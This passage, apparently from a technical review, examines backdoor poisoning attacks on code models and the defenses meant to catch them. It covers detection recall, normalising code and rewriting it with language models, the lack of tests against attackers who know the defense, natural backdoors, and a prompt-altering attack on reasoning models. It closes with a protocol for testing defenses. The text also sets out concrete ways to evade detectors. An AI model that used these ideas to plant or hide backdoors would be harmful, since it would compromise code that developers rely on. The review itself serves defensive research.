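Average recall for style triggers is 18 percent on CodeT5 and 21 percent on the larger StarCoder, which has 3 billion parameters. In three of the eight tests, the detector flagged a smaller share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, so it did worse than chance. But spectral signatures found more style triggers than dead-code triggers on StarCoder, so style triggers aren't always the hardest to detect.

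With CodeT5, even the best detector would leave the style trigger in about 8 percent of the remaining examples, and a backdoor would almost certainly survive. The much higher recall for AFRAIDOOR might not be enough either. If the 82 percent of its examples that spectral signatures caught were removed, about 2 percent of the remaining data would still be poisoned. AFRAIDOOR succeeded at least 88 percent of the time on CodeBERT at half that poisoning rate.

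The AFRAIDOOR results also add to the disagreement over spectral signatures. The recall figures of 82 and 44 percent are closer to those Le and colleagues found than to the much lower ones from Yang and colleagues.

The paper is inconsistent about its headline figure of 25.13 percent. According to the abstract, detection rates are 25.13 percent lower for style triggers than for other triggers, but according to the discussion of the CodeBERT results, the average detection rate is at most 25.13 percent.

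Twenty people with computer science backgrounds also looked for poisoned examples, in two groups of ten that decided by majority vote. The first group had learned about backdoors in image models and the second about backdoors in language models. The first group found 42 percent of the style triggers, 58 percent of AFRAIDOOR's, and 92 percent of the dead code, while the second found 50, 75, and 100 percent. These percentages are consistent with 12 poisoned functions per trigger. If so, the difference between 42 and 58 percent is two functions.

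Both groups did far better against AFRAIDOOR than the three engineers in the study by Yang and colleagues. Voting and the higher share of poisoned examples, about a quarter instead of 4 percent, probably helped.

### Imposing one style

A defender can remove a style trigger by rewriting all code so that each construct has only one form. Ye and colleagues tried this on a trigger that moves a "for" loop's stopping test from the top of the loop into its body. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

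| Form imposed on all code | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 89.09 | 93.72 |
| A different form of "for" loop | 5.21 | 7.15 | 8.99 |
| "While" loops in place of "for" loops | 86.15 | 88.95 | 93.60 |
| The trigger's own form | 96.55 | 99.23 | 99.98 |

Rewriting "for" loops into a different form stopped nearly every attack, and the model's accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of a model trained on clean data. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a rewriting rule that covers the construct the trigger uses.

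The other two results are harder to explain. The trigger is a "for" loop, so turning all "for" loops into "while" loops should change it. Perhaps the tool skipped unusual loops, or the converted loops still had their stopping condition in the body. Rewriting code into the trigger's form should make the pattern common in clean training code. That lowered attack success in the earlier test but raised it here.

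The rules also have to cover every part of a trigger that works on its own. One trigger, which combined an unusual loop with an unusual way of adding one to a variable, succeeded 83 percent of the time on average across the three poisoning rates. Without the unusual addition it still succeeded 81 percent of the time, but without the unusual loop the rate fell to 32 percent. Ye and colleagues consider style rules impractical as a general defense because programming languages offer many more choices than their 25 patterns. However, the test in the table imposes only one pattern at a time. A tool that standardised all nine types at once would stop every trigger on their list and take little computation to run.

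A standard style can also serve as the trigger. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who trains a code-writing model to produce vulnerable code when the developer's existing code follows a certain formatting style, then publishes the model. The attacker doesn't need to alter the developer's input, because automatic formatters add the trigger. The attack succeeded up to 95 percent of the time with one type of vulnerability. Reformatting every input into another style should remove such a trigger, but a defender who happened to choose the attacker's style would set off the backdoor on every input.

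### Letting a language model rewrite the code

Ye and colleagues also asked ten language models to rewrite poisoned code in a standard style. They tested 100 examples of each kind of trigger and counted how often the trigger disappeared. The bottom row of this table gives their averages, and the other rows show what simpler tools remove.

| Rewriting | Renaming trigger | Dead-code trigger | Style trigger |
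|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral local names | Removed | Stays | Stays, unless it consists of local names |
| Dead-code removal | Stays | Removed if the tool can prove that the code never runs | Stays |
| One form for each construct | Stays | Stays | Removed if a rule covers the construct |
| Language model | 97.4% removed | 98.6% removed (fixed dead code) | 63.5% removed |

Ye and colleagues say that static analysis and code review can deal with dead code, but compilers can't prove that many of the grammar's statements are dead. A language model can delete a test that looks pointless without proving that it's dead, and would probably delete most grammar triggers too, though this study didn't include them.

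For style triggers, the ten models' results ranged from 48 to 77 percent. Llama3-70b was the most effective. The model with 48 percent was the least effective, although the paper calls it the most effective.

These figures are the share of triggers that rewriting removes, which may differ from the share of attacks it stops. If the attacker poisons 15,000 of 300,000 functions with AFRAIDOOR and rewriting removes 97.4 percent of the triggers, 390 remain, which may well be enough to implant a backdoor. If the defender also rewrites inputs, only about 3 percent of triggered inputs would keep the trigger, so most attacks would fail even if the backdoor was implanted. With style triggers, more than a third of both the poisoned training examples and the triggered inputs would keep the trigger.

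Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, measured attack success directly, but on text, not code. They had a language model rewrite the training data before fine-tuning four other models on it. The average success rate of five backdoor attacks fell from 74.6 to 40.2 percent, or to 30.7 percent when the rewriting model also saw examples of harmless text. Their method tries to remove harmful content as well as triggers, so the result doesn't show how much removing triggers alone would lower the success rate.

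A language model may also keep a misleading name because it looks reasonable. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that wrong but plausible names persisted when the model reconstructed deliberately obscured code. AFRAIDOOR's names are often plausible, but the ten models still removed nearly all of its triggers, perhaps because their task was to standardise the code. Replacing every name with a neutral one avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on judging whether the original name fits.

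This kind of rewriting is slow when done one function at a time, which used to be a strong objection to it. *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and CodeLlama took about 36 seconds per function, so rewriting 450,000 functions one after another would take about 188 days. A defender can instead process many examples at once. Halloran and Bhatt did this on a single graphics processor, and the total time for rewriting, training and testing on their small dataset rose only from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.

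In tests by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4 removed 98 to 100 percent of hidden marks made from equivalent code, many more than the language models removed in the study by Ye and colleagues. The marks were watermarks, which dataset owners use to prove that someone trained a model on their data. Each watermark consists of two linked patterns, so changing one may be enough to remove it. Xiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for any kind of rewrite, which may have led to larger changes than a request for standard style.

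### Standard forms as a way to find poison

DeCoMa, the tool that Xiao and colleagues built to remove watermarks, normalises code to detect them. It replaces names, numbers and strings in expressions with placeholders, so that different versions of a pattern look the same, and splits names into words. It then counts how often each code element occurs with each word of the description, and removes the examples that contain unusually frequent pairs. A small set of clean code helps it ignore pairs that are common anyway.

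DeCoMa found every AFRAIDOOR example at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, but it also flagged 34 percent of the clean examples, so only about 13 percent of the flagged examples were poisoned. It flagged the same share of an entirely clean dataset, so a defender can't tell from its output whether an attack occurred. The repeated target sentence probably explains much of DeCoMa's success in finding poisoned examples. The repetition makes words such as "disk" common in descriptions, so they occur together with many ordinary code elements, however the attacker changed the names.

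In tests on watermarked code, models performed almost as well after cleaning, despite the lost data. A defender could rewrite the flagged examples instead of deleting them, which Xiao and colleagues estimate would take about 70 percent fewer resources than rewriting everything.

Whichever method the defender chooses, a defense-aware attacker could still use any regular feature of the code that the rewriting leaves unchanged.

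### What neutral names cost

Code models rely on names because names usually describe what the code does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names of functions, parameters and local variables with placeholders and measured how well models could still summarise the code. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

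| Model | Ordinary names throughout | Neutral names only in test code | Neutral names in training and test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.75 | 15.83 |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.75 | 19.24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 | 13.63 | 17.87 |

The last column applies to a defender who normalises everything. Scores there are 15 to 20 percent lower than with ordinary names, a much larger loss than most detectors cause by discarding clean examples. Part of the loss may reflect differences in wording, since reference summaries often contain the same words as the names. Training on an equal mix of original and neutral code kept CodeT5's score on ordinary code at 22.68, but would leave the triggers in half of the poisoned examples.

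Renaming identifiers lowers performance more on some tasks than on others. CodeBERT's code-search score fell from 93 to 73 without retraining, and *CLARC* (2026) found that every code-search model it tested got worse. When models had to infer a variable's type from the surrounding code, hiding its name lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found drops of about 9 to 12 points for summaries of single methods from one collection, but almost no change on competitive-programming code.

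*Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports a smaller drop. The thesis tested an unpoisoned model on adversarial inputs. After extra training on such inputs, the model had an F1 score of 65 percent, and adding a layer that replaced all names lowered it to 63. But the model had already learned to detect vulnerabilities from code with neutral names, so the 65 percent already included most of the loss from removing names. The test set also had only about 1,000 functions, so a two-point difference could be due to chance.

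Other evidence on adversarial inputs is more favourable to neutral names. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents on files whose variable names an attacker had chosen to steer the agents towards insecure code. The attack succeeded 31.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 6.6 percent when the same files had neutral names. The test doesn't show how a backdoored model would behave. For backdoors, the argument for neutral names is that they make the original and renamed functions identical.

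Stopping AFRAIDOOR may harm summarisation less than the scores suggest, because the defender only has to replace local variables. When Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time, the average score was 16.8 after changing a function's name, 18.5 after changing a parameter and 19.0 after changing a local variable. Keeping function names would preserve some of the most useful information, although the study doesn't measure the effect of replacing all the local variables and nothing else.

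## Which attackers the defense papers tested

KillBadCode found every poisoned example in all 20 of its developers' tests, but when STAB's developers tried it, it found at most 29 percent of the examples poisoned by AFRAIDOOR. Both results can be right because the two teams tested different attackers, so a defense's score is hard to interpret without knowing which attackers it was tested against.

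### An attacker who knows the defense

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning expect a defense's developers to test it against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack to get past it. The usual reference is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen out of thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples. The developers had already tried to attack their own defenses, but not hard enough.

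In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses meant to stop language models from obeying harmful requests or hidden instructions. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of them.

The closest case to code backdoors comes from image classifiers. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that a trained model's representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) designed attacks to break this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The attacks got past defenses of this kind and the backdoors still worked, so a model can learn a backdoor without clearly separating poisoned examples from clean ones. Nobody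 appears to have run an equivalent test on a code model.

The standard needs some adjustment for poisoned code. An attacker who poisons public code may get only one attempt and may never learn whether it worked, whereas someone attacking a finished language model can try an input, look at the answer and try again. The defender can also respond after the poisoned code is released, since a detector published next year can still clean training data collected today. But attackers can read published defenses and test their poisoned code against them before releasing it. They also choose the triggered inputs after the model and its defenses are in place. It is therefore realistic to assume that attackers know the defense, even though a data poisoner has fewer chances to use that knowledge.

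### Eight defenses and their attackers

The table below covers eight defenses for code models, two of which this report has not mentioned before. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents EliBadCode, which repairs a model that already has a backdoor. It searches for a short string of tokens that pushes most inputs into one class, then retrains the model's last layer to ignore that string. DeCE, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues propose in their paper on deceptive cross-entropy loss, changes the error that training minimises so that the model fits the poisoned examples less closely.

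| Defense | Triggers tested | Input-specific renaming tested? | Attacker designed against the defense | Models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures for code (2020) | Fixed and grammar dead code | No | None known | seq2seq, code2seq; naming methods |
| CodeDetector (2022) | Five kinds, including fixed names, dead code and code written by a language model | No | None known | CodeBERT and older networks; defects, clones, repair |
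| OSeqL (2023) | Single lines of dead code | No | Not reported | CodeBERT, CodeT5, PLBART, BART, RoBERTa; defects, clones |
| CodePurify (2024) | Fixed and grammar dead code, fixed names | No | None known | CodeBERT, CodeT5; tasks including defects and clones |
| DeCE (2024) | Fixed names, fixed dead code and AFRAIDOOR, among others | AFRAIDOOR is among the attacks | None known | Five models, including CodeGen; tasks including bug repair |
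| EliBadCode (2024) | A fixed name, a fixed fragment, AFRAIDOOR | Yes | Yes, with longer fixed names | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder, and StarCoder with one trigger; defects, clones, search |
| KillBadCode (2025) | Fixed and grammar dead code, name fragments, simple renaming | No | Yes, two attackers who pick natural-looking names | CodeBERT, and StarCoder for defects only; defects, clones, search, repair |
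| Semantic Consensus Decoding (2026) | A rare word, a sentence or the word "security" in the prompt | No | Discussed but not run | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder; writing Verilog |

The first two defenses are older than AFRAIDOOR, so their developers couldn't have tested against it. OSeqL's developers could have, since Bowen Xu worked on both OSeqL and AFRAIDOOR. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how OSeqL would perform on other kinds of trigger, and that new ones might defeat it.

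Largely the same group developed KillBadCode and EliBadCode. The researchers tested EliBadCode against AFRAIDOOR but left that attack out of the KillBadCode paper, so the first known result for KillBadCode against AFRAIDOOR came from researchers promoting a rival attack. Sun and colleagues also left out triggers written by a language model, because a person has to review the candidates. That is a practical reason, but CodeDetector had done worst on this kind of trigger.

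In several papers, the tested triggers suit the defense. OSeqL deletes single lines, and its developers tested triggers that occupy a single line. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* describes a defense that plays down the parts of a request that don't affect what the circuit does, and all three of its triggers are in those parts. Such tests are a reasonable first step because they show that the defense works as intended, but they can't show how many other triggers the same attacker could have used.

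### EliBadCode against AFRAIDOOR

EliBadCode does better against AFRAIDOOR than one might expect, since it looks for one short string and AFRAIDOOR doesn't use one. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with ranges covering CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The attacker poisoned 2 percent of the training data.

| Trigger | Before the defense, both tasks | After, defects | After, clones |
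|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function name | 98.5–100 | 0.2–2.4 | 3.2–5.9 |
| Fixed fragment added to names | 99.5–100 | 2.0–3.3 | 5.0–8.1 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 93.1–96.4 | 9.7–10.6 | 14.1–16.2 |

One possible explanation is that AFRAIDOOR's names all push the model towards the same class. A string that pushes strongly towards that class may use some of the same features, so retraining the last layer to ignore the string could also weaken the response to the names. Retraining alone doesn't explain the effect, because attacks on the models with fixed triggers still succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time in these two tasks after the researchers retrained those models on the same amount of clean data without the string.

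In defect detection, for every trigger, models repaired by EliBadCode classified fewer than 11 percent of triggered vulnerable functions as safe. That is lower than the 31 percent for an unpoisoned CodeBERT model in the KillBadCode tests. The repair may have overcorrected, making the models more likely to classify code with trigger-like names as vulnerable. If so, the low rates don't show how much of the original backdoor remains.

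The clone results are easier to interpret because unpoisoned models make this mistake only 1 or 2 percent of the time. With EliBadCode applied, AFRAIDOOR still succeeded about one time in seven, two to five times as often as fixed triggers. That is far less often than with no defense, but an attacker who can submit several inputs would still often succeed.

In code search, EliBadCode worked about equally well against all three triggers. It moved code containing a trigger from roughly 10 percent of the way down the search results to 25 percent. Without the attack, code in this test would have ranked around the middle, so the defense undid less than half of the attack's effect.

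According to the abstract, the repair lowers accuracy in defect detection by only 0.01 percent on average. In the detailed results for the fixed fragment, however, accuracy falls by 1.2 points, from 63.8 to 62.6 percent. The researchers probably wrote a fraction of 0.01 as a percentage, which would make the average loss one point, still a small drop.

### Attackers designed against KillBadCode and EliBadCode

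Both papers include attackers who know the defense, which puts them ahead of most work in the field, but those attackers were weak.

EliBadCode searches for five-token strings, so Sun and colleagues also tested longer triggers. With a ten-token trigger, the attack succeeded 4.8 percent of the time in defect detection and 9.2 percent in clone detection, compared with 0.2 and 6.3 percent for a five-token trigger. But they made the longer triggers by adding words to the end of the shorter one, so the search only had to find the part they shared. AFRAIDOOR, which was not designed to evade EliBadCode, succeeded more often than these longer triggers on both tasks.

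The KillBadCode tests have a similar problem. Besides the attacker who picks the least surprising combination of variable and fragment, the tests included one who uses a language model to find a word that fits its surroundings but still resembles a fixed trigger. KillBadCode's recall averaged 96 percent against the second attacker, about the same as against the first. But both attackers used CodeBERT to choose natural-looking triggers, so they weren't optimizing against the 4-gram model that KillBadCode uses to measure naturalness. The two models can give different results. For example, "rb" is unusual only according to the 4-gram model.

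The developers could easily have given the attacker the defender's own model, since a 4-gram model takes between 1 and 14 seconds to train and the clean code comes from a public benchmark. Testing that attacker would show whether naturalness is hard to fake or whether these attackers just measured it badly.

Sun and colleagues report recall and the false positive rate for these two attackers, but not the attack success rate after retraining. Their code-search training set has 251,820 examples, so about 2,500 were poisoned. The lowest recall for code search was 94 percent, which would leave about 150 poisoned examples in the set. Wang and colleagues implanted a backdoor in a summariser with only 20 poisoned examples, so high recall alone doesn't show that the attack failed.

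AFRAIDOOR and STAB, which cut KillBadCode's recall to below 30 percent, again did much better than the attackers who knew the defense. If an attack designed against a defense does worse than an existing attack that wasn't, the test has probably not found the defense's limits. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same weakness in tests of defenses against adversarial examples.

### A guarantee that covers only some attackers

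*Semantic Consensus Decoding* presents a theorem instead of a test. The defense runs the model on the full request and on a shortened version containing only the functional requirements, such as the width of an adder. It then compares the two runs' scores for each possible next token. If the scores differ a lot, the defense relies more on those from the shortened version.

Suppose the trigger shifts the scores by Δ. The defense reduces this shift to

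Δ × e^(−βΔ)

where β sets the strength of the defense. A small shift has little effect, and the defense cancels most of a large one. The expression is largest when Δ = 1/β, where it equals 1/(βe). For the recommended β of 1.5, the maximum is about 0.25. According to the theorem, no attacker can achieve a larger shift.

The theorem assumes that the trigger disappears when the request is shortened. If the attacker disguises the trigger as a functional requirement, both runs contain it and the defense has no difference to correct. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that such triggers are impractical, because changing the required function could make the circuit fail its tests, and a rare combination of requirements might never come up in a victim's requests. They also note that existing attacks don't use functional requirements as triggers. But those attackers had no reason to, since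 they weren't trying to evade this defense.

The theorem also has a gap. It assumes that the measured difference between the two runs equals Δ, but the defense averages squared differences over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, the measured difference would be only about 0.06, and the defense would keep 92 percent of the shift. The good test results suggest that the tested backdoors change many scores at once, but other backdoors might not.

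The researchers did not test an attacker who targets the defense. They did try removing the whole description and leaving only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs, which stopped every attack but lowered the share of correct circuits from 46 to 17 percent. This measures how much accuracy would be lost by fully protecting against triggers in the prompt, but not how the actual defense would handle a disguised trigger. They recommend using their defense as a first step, followed by tests of the circuit and checks for hidden hardware.

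### What the attack papers optimised

The attack papers have a related gap. The next table shows what each attacker optimised and which defenses the researchers tested against the finished attack.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Detector used in the design | Defenses tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar trigger | Nothing, since the statements are random | None | Spectral signatures |
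| AFRAIDOOR | The surrogate's output | None | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, ONION |
| STAB | The surrogate's output and the correctness of the code | None | Spectral signatures, ONION and KillBadCode |
| Style trigger | Rarity and speed of learning | None | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, BadActs, DAN, rewriting |

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* presents STAB, an attack meant to work even when defenses are in place. Its objective has one term for the target output and two that the paper describes as constraints on the code's correctness, but none that measures how likely a detector is to flag the result. STAB evades KillBadCode as a side effect of how it chooses names.

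The published results for AFRAIDOOR and STAB are for triggers that evade detection without having been optimised against a detector. An attacker who did optimise against one could probably do better, unless evading it made the backdoor harder to learn. Such a trade-off is likely at some point, because the victim's model needs the poisoned examples to have something in common, but nobody has measured where that point is for code.

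EliBadCode did well against AFRAIDOOR, but its performance against STAB is unknown. The STAB paper points out that EliBadCode handles classification and search but not generated text, which the paper's own tests use.

An attacker can also choose more carefully which examples to poison, but most defense papers poison a random selection. Lee and colleagues ranked examples by how strongly the trigger influenced a scoring model, then poisoned 0.1 percent of the defect-detection data, or about 22 functions. With grammar-generated dead code as the trigger, the attack success rate reached 73.9 percent, 18.1 points above the rate for an unpoisoned model. Random selection raised the rate by only 2.4 points over the same baseline. With a fixed new name as the trigger, careful selection produced a success rate of 92.8 percent. The study tested five kinds of trigger but not input-specific renaming, so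 it isn't clear whether AFRAIDOOR would benefit as much.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Securing Code Understanding* tested 44 combinations of model, task and target output for natural backdoors and found that they were widespread. The models ranged from CodeBERT to GPT-3.5.

The researchers searched for strings that pushed a normal model towards a chosen output. They attributed these natural triggers partly to the training data, where certain names happen to occur more often with one label than another. Changing how they trained the models made little difference. The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but they also worked on other models fine-tuned on the same data, so an attacker could look for them without access to the victim's model.

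Defenses that look for poisoned examples have little to find with natural backdoors, because nobody has tampered with the examples or their labels. Inputs with natural triggers were also deeply mixed with clean ones in the models' representations. Of the defenses in the study, only unlearning after training, which EliBadCode uses, reliably weakened the natural backdoors the researchers had detected.

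Natural triggers could be seen as ordinary adversarial examples, since a search that tries enough strings will often find one that fools a model. The researchers reply that natural triggers reflect patterns in the training data, whereas adversarial strings need not. The boundary seems hard to draw, especially when both come from a similar search. Either way, natural triggers matter for testing defenses because if a short string can fool an unpoisoned model, some of a poisoned model's mistakes may have nothing to do with the attacker's training examples.

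Natural backdoors also complicate claims about identifying poisoned models. Sun and colleagues report that EliBadCode raised no false alarms in a test of 24 models, but only six of those models were clean. Zero false alarms in six cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39 percent.

### Attacks without poisoned training data

Cleaning the training data also can't stop an attack that arrives with the user's request. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker who can alter a user's prompt can make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce harmful code or wrong answers. In their tests, the attack remained effective in 14 of 18 combinations of model and defense. The study covered three coding tasks and six reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

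The attack requires more access than data poisoning, because the attacker must control a service that edits the user's prompts or intercept them on the way to the model. Someone with that access might have simpler ways to cause harm. The evidence that people also miss the attack is weak, because it comes from two developers who looked at 35 examples. Still, the results on current models show that clean training data doesn't protect against every backdoor. They don't show whether spectral signatures or KillBadCode can detect AFRAIDOOR.

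### From CodeBERT to current models

Most of the evidence on code backdoors comes from small models. The five models in OSeqL's tests have between 110 and 256 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. They sorted code into two classes, whereas most current models write code or text.

Larger models don't seem to resist backdoors better. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, the average attack success rate without a defense rose from 79 percent for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 94 percent for one with 14 billion. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried. Attackers can therefore probably implant backdoors in current models through training data too.

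Whether a defense carries over to other models depends on what it examines. KillBadCode cleans the training data before training, so its recall doesn't depend on which model is trained. But a larger model might learn the backdoor from fewer leftover poisoned examples. Spectral signatures depend on a model's representations, and the best settings differed between CodeBERT and CodeT5, so there is little reason to expect either model's settings to suit a much larger one.

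EliBadCode also tries each possible target output in turn, which is easy with two classes but impractical for free text. During the search, its developers' server could handle only 30 clean examples at a time, even though the main models tested were small. Larger models would need more memory.

Semantic Consensus Decoding has the best evidence on how a defense performs across model sizes. With the defense, the attack success rate was 3.2 percent for the smallest model and 4.3 percent for the largest. The tests used only Verilog prompts with triggers in ordinary English, so they don't show how well the defense works against renamed variables in code.

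The other two recent defense papers, EliBadCode and KillBadCode, each include a test on StarCoder with about 1 billion parameters, but neither test shows much about the effect of model size. EliBadCode used only a fixed function name as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 3 to 5 percent of the time after the repair. KillBadCode tested five triggers in defect detection. After cleaning, the model called 57 percent of triggered vulnerable functions safe, about the same as an unpoisoned StarCoder, which suggests that the defense worked. But a model that misses more than half of vulnerable functions without any attack is a poor subject for this test. StarCoder was also slightly less accurate than CodeBERT on this task, despite being larger.

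More capable models might also recognise a wider range of triggers. When GPT-5 reworded the prompts in one set of Verilog tasks, it sometimes replaced the trigger word "security" with a synonym. After this rewording, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 percent on DeepSeek-Coder and 14 percent on CodeLlama. The researchers conclude that Qwen2.5-Coder responds more readily to related words. But on the other set of tasks, the success rate was between 46 and 51 percent for all three models, so the difference may come from the tasks. If stronger models generalise this way, they could learn AFRAIDOOR's varied names from fewer examples than CodeBERT needs.

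The largest model tested with AFRAIDOOR appears to be the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder, in the study by Ye and colleagues. The detection rates in this literature are best treated as hypotheses for current models that write code.

### Why the tests stay narrow

Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. In the KillBadCode study, training one poisoned CodeBERT model took between 33 minutes and 24 hours, depending on the task. Training one for each of the 20 combinations of trigger and task would take about 180 hours, and checking a defense requires training another set on the cleaned data. Testing against an attacker who adjusts the attack after each attempt multiplies that time.

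Limited compute is a better excuse for testing few attackers with some defenses than with others. Testing spectral signatures requires training a model to get the representations. KillBadCode needs no such model and takes between 5 and 43 minutes per dataset, so its developers could have tried many more attackers and retrained models only for the most successful ones.

Researchers also disagree about what a realistic attacker can do. In Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's paper and the KillBadCode paper, the attacker alters some of the training data. In the OSeqL and EliBadCode papers, the attacker may train the whole model and publish it. AKRASIA's attacker does not alter the training data at all. Developers can always choose an attacker that suits their defense, and critics can always propose a stronger one. Without a shared set of attackers, a missing test may reflect an honest disagreement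 about what is worth testing.

The papers state some of these gaps as limits. KillBadCode states that it doesn't look for triggers in comments and needs some clean code. EliBadCode needs clean examples and full access to the model. It leaves out dead code on the grounds that people or analysis tools can easily spot it. The three engineers' results support the claim about people, at least when the poison is common, but compilers can't prove that every statement from the grammar is dead.

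It would be unfair to call a defense a failure for missing an attack outside its stated scope. But readers often see only the headline figure, and "100 percent recall" sounds as if it covers all poisoned code.

### A test protocol for defenders

A team developing or choosing a defense could use the following steps. The early ones take little effort and may rule out a defense before the team starts the more demanding ones.

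1. **Describe the attacker.** State whether the attacker controls training examples, the training process or only the input, and what they know about the defense.
2. **Vary the trigger.** Use fixed dead code, grammar dead code, one fixed name, and input-specific renaming from both AFRAIDOOR and STAB. Add a style trigger if the defense claims to cover any change to the code.
3. **Measure the starting point.** Check that each backdoor works without the defense. Also run the triggered inputs through an unpoisoned model, because in defect detection it may give the target output for 30 to 60 percent of them.
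4. **Use small amounts of poison.** Test 5 and 1 percent for comparison with earlier work, then 0.1 percent and a fixed number such as 20 or 250 examples. Include examples that the attacker chose carefully, and don't give the defense the true poisoning rate.
5. **Give an attacker the defense.** This attacker should have the detector's code, its settings and any model it uses to score examples. If the resulting attack does worse than plain AFRAIDOOR or STAB, keep working on it before reporting success.
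6. **Retrain and count.** Train new models on the cleaned data, several times for each setting. Report the attack success rate over all triggered inputs, with the number of inputs, as well as recall and the share of clean examples flagged. If the defense also filters inputs, give the results with and without the filter.
7. **Include a current model.** Repeat the most informative tests on at least one recent model that writes code or text. If that costs too much, limit the claim to the models tested.
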